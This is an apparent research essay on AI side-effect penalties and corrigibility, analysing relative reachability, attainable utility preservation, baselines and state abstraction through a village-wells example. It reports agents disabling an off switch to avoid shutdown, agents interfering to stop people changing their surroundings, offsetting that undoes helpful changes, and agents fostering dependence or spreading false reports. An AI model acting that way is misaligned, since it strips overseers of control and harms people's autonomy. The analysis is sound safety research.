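Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe the general form of this problem. A state can stay accessible even when access has come to depend entirely on other agents or outside forces. They argue that an assistant could therefore weaken a bystander's influence over what happens without changing any measure based on reachability. This holds for the undiscounted version of the well case, where the penalty is 0. The discounted version gives a small penalty, but it reflects the agent's delay, not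 the villagers' loss of control.

The opposite error occurs when people can restore something and the agent cannot. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a side effect as reversible if either the agent or somebody else can undo it. In its example, a robot marks a wall. Repainting fixes the damage, but the robot may need outside help to do it. Unless the model predicts that help, the robot receives the same penalty as it would for a permanent mark.

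For a village with a single well and no other irreversible losses, the two errors look like this:

| Who can restore the well | Undiscounted penalty | Maximum penalty with γᵣ = 0.99 | The villagers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 | Dependent on the agent for water |
| Only the agent, in ten steps | 0 | 0.048 | Dependent on the agent for water or for a new well |
| Only the villagers, but the model does not predict that they will | 1/2 | 1/2 | Inconvenienced until they repair it |
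| Only the villagers, and the model predicts a repair within ten steps | 0 | 0.048 | Inconvenienced until they repair it |

An agent with the model in the third row would work hard to avoid damage that the villagers could mend in an afternoon. It would also treat damage as trivial if it knew how to make the repairs, even if the damage left the villagers dependent on it. Better prediction of human behaviour would correct the third row but not the second, where the prediction is already accurate.

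### The off switch

An off switch also gives the operators an alternative, since it lets them do without the agent. In the off-switch test, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted from Turner and colleagues, the agent cannot both finish its task and leave the switch alone, so the desired behaviour is to accept the shutdown and receive no reward.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when only decreases were penalized, but left it alone when all changes were penalized.

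The penalty did not register the operators' loss of their switch because that baseline already included the shutdown. An agent that is off cannot reach any state with a working switch, so an agent that disables the switch loses almost no reachable states compared with the baseline.

The same formula would protect the switch well only if no shutdown were coming, because the baseline would then contain a running agent and a working switch. If the model recorded the switch as a separate feature, permanently disabling it would make half of all states unreachable.

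A starting-state baseline avoids this, because the switch works at the start. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with that baseline left the switch alone under every penalty they tested, and suggest this is probably because disabling it is irreversible. The protection may not be dependable, though. Turner and colleagues' agent with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had chosen the best of eight weights, which went up to 300. Krakovna and colleagues also report that the difference between penalizing decreases and penalizing all changes disappeared in another test, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

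Penalizing all changes protects the off switch only because the penalty counts the agent's large gain from escaping shutdown. It still does not count the operators' loss. Breaking a well offers the agent no comparable gain, so the same mechanism would not protect the well.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a separate condition for the off switch alongside an attainable utility term. The switch counts as functional in a state if the agent shuts down when it waits there and the human replies "off". This directly tests whether a human choice still has its effect. A designer could write a similar test for whether a villager who works a well's pump gets water, and the result would not depend on whether the agent could repair the pump. But the designer would have to think of the well first, which general penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

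### Giving some states more weight

A vase costs as much as a well because the formula counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state s its own weight wₛ, since people care about some states much more than others:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₛ wₛ · max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The original formula is the case in which every weight is 1/|S|.

Lindner and colleagues show why a penalty needs some information of this kind. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the overall strength of the penalty will not fix that. Krakovna has also said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values.

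However, weights on states are an awkward way to supply the information, because each weight applies to a complete description of the world. If nobody cares about the vase, the designer gives equal weight to any two states that differ only in whether it is broken. When the weights add up to 1, breaking the vase still puts half the total weight out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. To reduce that penalty to zero, the designer would have to put all the weight on states in which the vase is broken. It would be simpler to leave the vase out of the model.

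Weights also cannot make the penalty largest for breaking the last working well. Breaking the third well while the other two work puts four combinations out of the agent's reach, all those in which the third well works. Breaking it after the others puts only one of those four out of reach, the one in which it works alone. So if no weight is negative, the penalty for breaking a given well last can never exceed the penalty for breaking it first. If the designer wants to treat the wells alike, the best choice is to put a weight of 1/3 on each of the three combinations with exactly one working well, which makes the penalty for each loss 1/3. To penalize only the loss of the last well, the designer would have to change the model itself, for example by recording only whether the village has any working well.

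Krakovna and colleagues mention learning the weights from human feedback. The weights might also be inferred from the way people have already arranged the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting on their preferences for some time. If a fragile vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, the people there have probably taken care not to break it.

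The algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past assumes that a person, Alice, has acted for T steps before the robot arrives. Her reward in a state s is θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ gives the weight of each. For any θ, the algorithm can simulate what Alice might have done, assuming she usually, but not always, chooses well. It then looks for the θ under which the state the robot finds is most probable. The robot acts on a combination of this inferred reward and its assigned task.

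These weights avoid the difficulty with the vase because they apply to features, and a feature nobody cares about can have a weight of zero. A weight on the number of working wells would still penalize the third loss the same as the first, unless the designer added a feature for having no well at all. The more serious problem is that a backup nobody uses might get no weight.

One of Shah and colleagues' tests suggests that it might not. They put a vase far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would not have broken it whether or not she cared about vases, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Relative reachability, which uses no information about Alice, avoided it. When the researchers no longer told the algorithm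 where Alice had started, it had to consider starting points from which she would have had a reason to walk through the vase, and the robot went round it.

Low use can also look like a lack of interest. In another test, the robot finds two apples in a basket and correctly infers that Alice wants apples. But if the algorithm assumes that she has been at work for much longer than she has, it concludes that she did not care much about them, since she could have picked many more. In a third test, Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm infers that she wants the train to run and does not want batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes the two preferences. It solves the task but assigns a negative weight to her remaining battery.

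Whether the algorithm could infer that people value a backup well therefore depends on what they have had to do to keep it. If the well silts up without regular clearing and still works, somebody has been clearing it, and the algorithm could infer that they value it. It could infer the same if a farmer has ploughed around a well for years. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a spotless carpet on a convenient route shows that people have chosen not to walk on it. But a deep, sturdy well in a corner that nobody visits would provide no such evidence.

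The loss of a natural spring would register even less. Shah and colleagues point out that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but their algorithm would not infer this preference because people did nothing to put the oxygen there. Many of the most important alternatives to a supplier also exist without human effort.

These tests used tiny grids, hand-written features and known rules for how the world changes, so they show which mistakes are possible but not how common they would be. Still, they give designers who care about fallbacks a reason to keep some weight on every state, even where the evidence of human interest in it is weak.

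### When a registered loss is still worth causing

Breaking a well gives the agent a net benefit if its gain exceeds the weighted penalty, β · d. With β = 50, the weighted penalties for the three wells in the village are 25, 12.5 and 6.25.

Suppose the agent would gain a reward of 15 by building on the site of each well, with no discount on later reward. Breaking one well would not be worthwhile, because the agent would gain 15 and incur a penalty of 25. Breaking two would gain it 30, still less than the penalty of 37.5. But breaking all three would gain it 45 for a penalty of 43.75, so the agent breaks all three. Because each well adds less to the penalty than the one before, an agent that gains the same amount from each will either spare them all or destroy them all.

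Raising β to 60 would save the wells in this case, since the penalty for breaking all three would be 52.5. But if the agent also has a useful job worth 20 that requires an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs, no value of β gets the job done and leaves the wells standing. The penalty for all four losses together is 15/16 of β, and the job and the three sites are worth 65 in total. The agent therefore does nothing if β is above about 69, and if β is any lower, its best plan is to do the job and destroy every well.

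The result depends on how much the sites are worth to the agent. If each were worth only 1, then with any β between about 7 and 40 the agent would do the job and spare the wells. A penalty can therefore prevent damage that gains the agent little, even if it cannot stop an agent that gains a lot by destroying people's alternatives.

A designer would not know these numbers in advance. On AXRP, Krakovna described the default method as starting with a high β and lowering it until the agent begins to do something. This works if the agent is both useful and careful over a wide range of values. That was true in the Box environment, but she did not know whether it would hold in more complex ones. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers β in fixed steps could jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one. Even the smallest steps would not help in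 the village with the valuable sites.

Turner and colleagues found a similar threshold in their experiments, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. An agent can't pursue auxiliary goals after the episode ends, so with their scaling the penalty for finishing was exactly the weight λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, noted that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose this weight. They proposed a related method that raises the weight after each observed failure and lowers it after safe actions. This can keep the long-run failure rate close to a target, but it helps less when the first failure is the loss of the last well.

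Another option is to stop trading losses against rewards. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) constrains an agent's effect on the people it serves and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the reverse order in their earlier work, where the agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as a fixed allowance for lost performance permits. They consider this unsuitable where side effects threaten safety.

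The omelette objection to a flat ban on irreversible change is weaker against a narrow rule, such as one requiring that the village always have a working well. Such a rule would hold however large the reward for breaking it, and it would forbid destroying the last working well but not the earlier ones.

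## Which losses disappear in a coarse description of the world?

An agent cannot follow a rule that the village must always have a working well if its model doesn't record whether wells work. A side-effect penalty has the same limit because it depends only on differences that the model represents. Every model leaves things out, so it represents many different situations as the same state. If the situations with and without some alternative are represented as the same state, the agent receives no penalty for the loss of that alternative.

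Researchers call this state abstraction. An abstraction is a function φ that assigns each detailed state s to a group φ(s), and many detailed states can share a group. Suppose that relative reachability treats the groups as its states. If the agent destroys something and the result falls in the same group as the baseline, then φ(sₜ) = φ(s′ₜ), and for every group z

R(φ(s′ₜ); z) − R(φ(sₜ); z) = 0

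The formula subtracts a number from itself, so the penalty is zero however much people have lost.

### Four descriptions of the same wells

The table compares the eight-state description of the constructed village with three coarser ones. As before, nobody can rebuild a broken well, and the agent supplies water throughout.

| What the model records | Number of states | Penalty for the first well | Second well | Third well |
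|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each well works | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| How many wells work | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Whether water is available | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether some source other than the agent exists | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the model records only whether water is available, losing the wells adds no penalty, because water still comes out of the agent's pipe. Even if the agent later shut the tap and left the village without water, the undiscounted penalty would stay at zero, because the agent could reopen the tap at any time.

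The last description also has only two states, one in which the village can refuse the agent's water and one in which it can't. After the first two losses, the village can still refuse. The third loss makes that state, one of the two, unreachable. This description tracks the villagers' dependence better than the eight-state description, which gives the smallest penalty to the loss that matters most. The result depends on which differences the designer keeps, so a coarse model can do better than a detailed one, and two equally coarse models can give opposite answers.

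The last description is also flawed because it omits the risk that a village with only one well will depend on the agent if that well breaks down. A count of working wells at least penalizes the loss of each spare.

The two-state model is also a poor guide for planning. Breaking the last well would end the village's independence, but the agent could not predict this without knowing how many wells were left. The designer can avoid this problem by letting the agent plan with the detailed model and calculating the penalty over sets of states. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that relative reachability can use sets of states in this way. Doing so leaves the figures in the table unchanged.

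### As coarse as people's preferences allow

Somebody still has to choose which states to group together. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function, which stands for what people want. It would have to distinguish the colours of vases if people prefer green ones to red ones, but it could ignore how the molecules in a vase are arranged if nobody cares about that. A description with a single state for everything would be too coarse, because it could not register any preference.

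This works well for vases, which people care about directly. A backup well is harder to handle because its value lies in what might happen later. While the agent's pipe is running, a villager with a backup well has the same water as one without. If "the human reward function" means how well off people are now, the two situations count as equal and the designer should merge them under the rule. If it includes how well off people can expect to be, the rule might keep them separate, depending on what the model predicts.

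Krakovna hoped the agent would learn suitable features by itself. A household assistant trained on tasks people assign would come to represent objects such as vases, probably in the higher layers of its neural network. The designer could then define the penalty over those features. She had not tried this and did not know how practical it would be.

I think this would be risky for fallbacks, because training on tasks rewards an agent for representing whatever the tasks involve.

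An agent trained to deliver water would learn about pipes, pressure and tanks. It might represent a well only as an obstacle in the path of a pipe, recording its location but not whether it gives water.

### When a model has to keep the backup separate

The theory of state abstraction gives a more exact account of what different kinds of merging preserve. Li, Walsh and Littman sorted earlier proposals into five types in 2006, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize them. The strictest preserves the one-step model, and its best-known form is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states x and y may share a group only if, for every action a,

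R(x, a) = R(y, a), and P(z | x, a) = P(z | y, a) for every group z

Here R is the immediate reward, and P(z | x, a) is the probability that the next state falls in group z. The other types preserve less. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a range from bisimulation, the finest, to grouping states only by the best action in each.

To apply this to a backup, suppose a village has one well, which works unless someone breaks it and which nobody can rebuild. The reward is 1 for each day the villagers have water and 0 otherwise. Each day the agent either pumps or stops. We compare a state in which the well works with one in which it is broken, with the agent pumping in both.

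| What the merging preserves | May it merge the two states if the model includes stopping? | May it merge them if the agent always pumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward only | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards and next-state probabilities for every action (bisimulation) | No | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | No | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | No | Yes |
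| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes |
| The best action | Yes | Yes |

The first row is what Krakovna's rule becomes if the human reward function covers only the present. It is not one of the five types, and it always discards the backup. Bisimulation keeps the backup if the model includes stopping, because stopping gives a reward of 1 when the well works and 0 when it does not. If the agent in the model always pumps, the two villages have identical futures and even bisimulation can merge them.

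Side-effect penalties usually include a no-op, but it can represent a withdrawal only if the water stops when the agent does nothing. If the pump runs on its own for a while, both villages still have water after one step of inaction, so the model must represent a withdrawal in another way.

The row for the best action and its value is the most worrying. Pumping is a best action in both states and leads to the same total reward, so a model of this type can drop the well even though it includes stopping. Walsh and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid world, where a colour variable affected the cost of an action the agent never needed to take. An abstraction that preserved the value of every action kept the colour, but one that preserved only the best action and its value dropped it. They note that the second type gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning,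 which makes it attractive to anyone who wants a model "as coarse as possible".

In Emerson's theory, a supplier has power because it could withdraw, even if it never does. A model that keeps only what matters to the best course of action can leave out this possibility. The designer can prevent that by modelling withdrawal as an event that could happen whatever the agent intends, such as a breakdown or a bankruptcy. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each day of stopping for good, and the discount factor is 0.99. The village with a well can expect a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The village without one can expect 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The best action then has different values in the two states, so the model must distinguish them.

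If the daily chance is only 1 in 10,000, the second figure rises to about 99. An exact method would still separate the states, but a designer who merges states with nearly equal values would drop the well from the description. Approximate merging is sensible when a model is too large, and Walsh and colleagues suggest inexact matching for later work. But it is dangerous for backups against unlikely failures, because their expected value can be small even when losing them would be a disaster.

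### Air molecules

On AXRP, Filan raised a difficulty with keeping every detail in the description, since an agent cannot return all the air molecules in a room to their earlier positions. Krakovna agreed that a usable description has to work at a higher level.

Too much detail can make the penalty useless as well as large. Suppose the model tracks the air, which the agent irreversibly disturbs whenever it moves, and a quarter of all modelled states are reachable from the baseline. Once the agent walks across the village square, it can reach none of those states, because the air will never again match any of them. The penalty is 1/4. If the agent also destroys all three wells, the penalty is still 1/4, even though the model records the wells perfectly, because walking across the square already made all of those states unreachable.

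Attainable utility preservation can have a version of this problem if its auxiliary rewards are random functions of such a detailed state. Most of the variation in those rewards would come from the state of the air, and very little from anything people need.

Limiting the agent's senses would remove some irrelevant differences between states. If the agent cannot detect air currents, it will treat rooms that differ only in their currents as the same. But such a limit could also hide a poisonous gas, or a chemical in the groundwater that villagers cannot taste. The designer needs to filter by what matters to people rather than by what people or machines can easily perceive.

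### What people know

A model with a sensible level of physical detail may still leave out whether people know how to use what they have. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the term "epistemic side effects" for changes to what people or other agents know or believe that the agent's objective did not specify. One of their examples is a changed password, which locks the owner out of an account even though the account and its contents are intact. They point out that reward functions usually depend on the state of the environment, not on beliefs.

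They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. To cook a meal, a robot needs utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and it may put them back in either. A person who did not see what the robot did comes in afterwards. The person cannot see into closed cupboards, so they look first where things used to be. With an ordinary reward, the robot put everything in one cupboard because that was quicker. A person who wanted the dishes then lost 7 points, one for each extra action. In another version, the person would check only one cupboard and never finished the task, although every dish was still in the kitchen.

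A second robot considered the person's interests but assumed that the person could see everything. It put everything in the cupboard that was more convenient for the person, who then lost a point by looking for the utensils in the wrong place. A third robot used Klassen and colleagues' method, which estimates how well the person will do given what the person has observed. It lost 4 points by returning each item to its original cupboard, and the person lost none.

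These demonstrations are tiny. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave them to the robot, and their method penalizes a false belief only if it makes the person do worse at the task. But the demonstrations show how an alternative can become useless while every object needed for it survives. Similarly, if the agent spread a false report that a village's wells were poisoned, the villagers would stop using them, but a model that recorded only the condition of the wells would show no change.

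Relative reachability can miss a loss even if the description includes a feature for beliefs. If the agent changes a password and keeps the new one, it can tell the owner the new password at any time, so the undiscounted penalty is zero, as it was for the padlocked wells. The penalty would rise if the agent discarded the password and nobody could reset it.

### What people can still do unaided

Skill raises a similar problem, but it can fade without any single act destroying it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen while they work, and doctors who rely on it may get worse at finding growths without it.

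In an observational study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared how often endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI, before and after they began using AI routinely (Fortune, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

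The design cannot establish that, because in a before-and-after comparison, changes in the patients or in working conditions could also produce a fall. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing and concludes that the evidence does not show how large or lasting such effects are.

A later trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

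| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced endoscopists were also gaining practice over roughly two years, which might have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also presents the results it discusses as reassuring.

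So it remains uncertain whether AI assistance weakens this skill. If it does, a model that records only whether doctors find the growths would not register the loss as long as the AI keeps working, just as a model that records only the water supply would not register the loss of the wells. A model with a feature for unaided skill could register the decline in skill, and the penalty might be substantial if the agent could not retrain the doctors. But someone would have to measure that skill by regularly asking doctors to work without the AI.

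### What another supplier would be willing to do

People can also lose an alternative because somebody else stops offering it. Suppose a neighbouring town used to send a water tanker to the village on request. Once the agent starts supplying water, the requests stop. The tanker is still in its garage and the road is still open, but the town has sold the spare parts, moved the driver to other work and decided not to serve the village again.

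A model that records only the tanker and the road would represent the old situation and the new one as the same state. To distinguish them, it would need separate features for the town's capacity and willingness to deliver, and willingness is hard to observe. An agent that learns its model from experience would have little chance to discover the omission, because the two situations differ only in how the town responds to a call for help, and nobody calls while the agent's water is running.

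Likewise, in Emerson's example, a description that lists only which loan agencies exist would change if an agency closed but not if it refused to lend.

### One number for a whole game board

A neural network can learn the description instead of a designer choosing it by hand. In 2020, researchers tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, using an auxiliary reward based on a learned description. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

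Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took up that challenge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agent earned reward for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Green patterns earned it nothing and were easy to damage, so they stood for things people would want left alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of a game with where they would have been if the agent had not interfered.

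The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the game. The researchers used these to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. In the main experiments the compressed version was a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect from different situations. During the main training, the usual penalty applied to changes in that ability.

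| Task | Side effects compared with an agent that had no penalty | Reward compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Slightly higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This was an advance on grids with a few dozen states, since SafeLife has billions. The researchers also tried a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting condition. It protected green cells well when the rest of the board was still, but the agent often earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned none, probably because many cells changed whatever it did and the penalty counted these irrelevant details.

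In most settings, side effects increased when the autoencoder could use more numbers in its compressed description, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder for the agent to learn. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number is enough because destroying patterns reduces the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any one of them will register the damage.

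If that is right, the auxiliary reward could protect green cells without describing them. But it would protect an alternative only if losing it changed what the agent could achieve. Losing a well that the agent never uses might have almost no effect on its prospects for any goal. The compression could make this worse. An autoencoder that reduces each image to one number will tend to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding a typical image. Many fallbacks resemble a small, unchanging object in a corner, which helps very little.

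SafeLife cannot show how often this would happen, because it models no one besides the agent. The green cells are also common and plainly visible, unlike a password or a neighbour's willingness to help.

### Files, databases and accounts

Changes are easier to record when the agent works in software. Kovalenko and Redchych's count of unconfirmed deletions and messages measures whether the user agreed to an action, but not what the user could do afterwards. A user might well confirm deleting an old folder without noticing that it held the only backup.

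With a fuller record, one could compare files, databases and accounts before and after the agent's work. Suppose a small company lets an agent take over the customer records that staff used to keep in a spreadsheet.

| What the record covers | A lost alternative it could show | A lost alternative it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent deleted the spreadsheet | Staff have forgotten how to run the business from it |
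| Databases | The agent removed the table that another program used | The other program's maker no longer offers support |
| Accounts | The agent removed a manager's access or changed a password | The manager has access but does not know about it |
| Actions | The agent cancelled a rival service | The rival service lapsed because the agent did not renew it |

Even the losses in the middle column would need interpretation. A count of changes gives a deleted spreadsheet the same weight as a deleted temporary file. To tell them apart, the evaluator could try to complete the company's main tasks with the agent switched off, once before its work and once after. This would reveal a missing spreadsheet or a lost permission. If the company's own staff carried out the test, it could also reveal what they had forgotten.

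## Which losses does the choice of baseline excuse?

A test that compares a company before and after an agent's work counts everything that changed in between, including changes the staff wanted and made themselves. Side-effect penalties can have the same fault, depending on the baseline. The agent pays only for differences from the baseline, so a loss that the baseline also contains costs it nothing. Most work uses one of three baselines. For an agent that has acted for t steps, they are:

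- **Starting state (s₀):** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start (sₜ⁽⁰⁾):** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing for all t steps.
- **Stepwise inaction (sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾):** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

### When villagers close their own well

Suppose the villagers fill in one of their three wells to make room for a school, and the agent has nothing to do with it. The agent can no longer reach any state in which that well works. With a starting-state baseline, it therefore receives a penalty of 1/2 at every step from then on, just as if it had filled in the well itself. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping the villagers from filling in the well.

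Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they test for it in a small grid called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square towards a customer each time the agent acts. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. A score of 1 means the agent left the sushi alone, and 0 means it removed it. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalties with the starting-state baseline increased interference.

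Plain unreachability did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could never get back to the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did.

The 2020 paper on future tasks by Krakovna and colleagues turns the idea into a definition. Let π′ be a baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. Now remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the side-effect term, r_aux. The value of a policy π is then

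W_π(s₀) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(sₖ)]

An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by acting. It has an interference incentive if some policy has a higher value than π′.

The paper's smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from x₀ to x₁ and cannot return, but the agent can hold it in x₀. The agent earns the future task reward without any baseline, and F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that its next task will be to reach x₀ or x₁. Holding the world in x₀ keeps both tasks possible, so the agent gains by interfering whenever

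F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

Let x₀ be a village with a well, and x₁ the same village after its people have filled the well in. If γ is 0.99, the agent has a reason to stop them unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first, meaning that the agent is nearly certain nobody will want the well again.

On AXRP, Filan read out Krakovna's warning that such an agent might try to control its environment to keep it stable and prevent people from eliminating options, which would be "not great for human autonomy". An agent that guards wells against their owners preserves the village's fallback, but the villagers no longer decide what happens to it.

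The starting-state baseline excuses no losses, which is its one advantage here. If an alternative disappears, the agent is penalized, however slow or indirect the cause. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change. But the people whose alternatives are at stake also cause change. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, drop this baseline early in their review because they consider the stagnation it causes undesirable.

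### What would have happened anyway

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the villagers who wanted a school fill in their well in the baseline too, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in deterministic worlds, the future task reward with this baseline creates no incentive to interfere. In the 2020 version of the Sushi test, an exact agent interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. A neural-network approximation averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without a baseline and 0.05 with one.

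Chance makes the comparison harder. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen when it would have happened anyway, and should leave the vase alone the other 90% of the time. The agent can't work out which case it is in from an average over both. The paper suggests comparing runs that share the same random seed, which is possible in a simulator but has no obvious equivalent outside one.

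The same difficulty affects losses that might have happened later anyway. Suppose the agent destroys a village's only well, and its model gives a 60% chance that the villagers would have abandoned the well by now for a mains supply. Averaging over the two possibilities lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 0.2. Nobody can check the 60% estimate, because destroying the well removed the chance to find out.

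This baseline excuses only what people would have done without the agent. If the villagers neglect their wells because the agent supplies water, the wells still work in the baseline, so the agent is penalized in full. That is the right result for dependence, but it also brings back some of the interference problem, since an agent that supplies water could lower its penalty by forcing the villagers to keep clearing the wells. The formal definition does not rule this out, because it covers only an agent without a task. Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition leaves other policies unranked. Krakovna agreed that this could matter once the agent has a task, and said she had no good answer.

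Which losses are excused also depends on what "nothing" means. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed the comparison in 2017, meant a world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. For example, villagers who see a pumping station go up may cancel their order for a new hand pump before the station has pumped anything. That loss also occurs in the idle-agent baseline, which therefore excuses it, but not in the no-agent baseline.

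### Putting the vase back

Inaction from the start has a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a second conveyor belt carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt and should then stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty took the vase off, then put it back on the belt to break. The researchers call this offsetting.

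The agent does this because the vase breaks in the baseline. While the vase is intact, states where it is broken are a few steps further away than in the baseline, so the agent incurs a small penalty at every step. Breaking the vase ends the penalty, and the agent has already collected its reward. Without discounting, and with gains set to zero, the problem disappears because the agent could still break the vase at any time, so it has lost nothing.

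These are the scores for relative reachability with gains set to zero:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase, discounted | Vase, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Inaction from the start | Close to 1 | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

Offsetting could destroy alternatives that the agent itself created. If a village pays an agent once to rescue a collapsing well, the agent may let the well collapse after collecting the payment, because the well is gone in the baseline.

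Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that relied on it. Suppose an agent laid water pipes for a village ten years ago and its contract has now ended. The baseline is a world where the pipes were never laid, so under a discounted penalty the agent gains by digging them up. The village would still have working wells in that world, but the real villagers relied on the pipes and let their wells silt up years ago. Removing the pipes brings the world closer to the baseline in one respect and leaves the villagers with no water.

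Krakovna raised a further difficulty on AXRP. If an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted differs more and more from the real one, and eventually the comparison no longer seems relevant.

### Paying once: stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. It takes the world as the agent's earlier actions left it and replaces only the latest action with inaction. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes an intact vase, so putting the vase back would count as a new change. The penalty applies to each change only once, when the agent makes it.

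Comparing states only one step after each action misses effects that arrive later. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. The usual remedy is to compare two inaction rollouts, one from the current state and one from the baseline. Each rollout predicts what follows if the agent does nothing from that point on.

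Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, so anything that happens after that step escapes. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps. If Iₖ(s) is the state that follows s after k steps of inaction, the rollout value of a state y is

RV(s; y) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(Iₖ(s); y)

This is a weighted average of how reachable y remains as time passes, with less weight on later steps. It replaces R in the relative reachability formula. For a village with one irreplaceable well, an action that makes the well fail n steps later has a penalty of γⁿ/2, and one that destroys it immediately has a penalty of 1/2.

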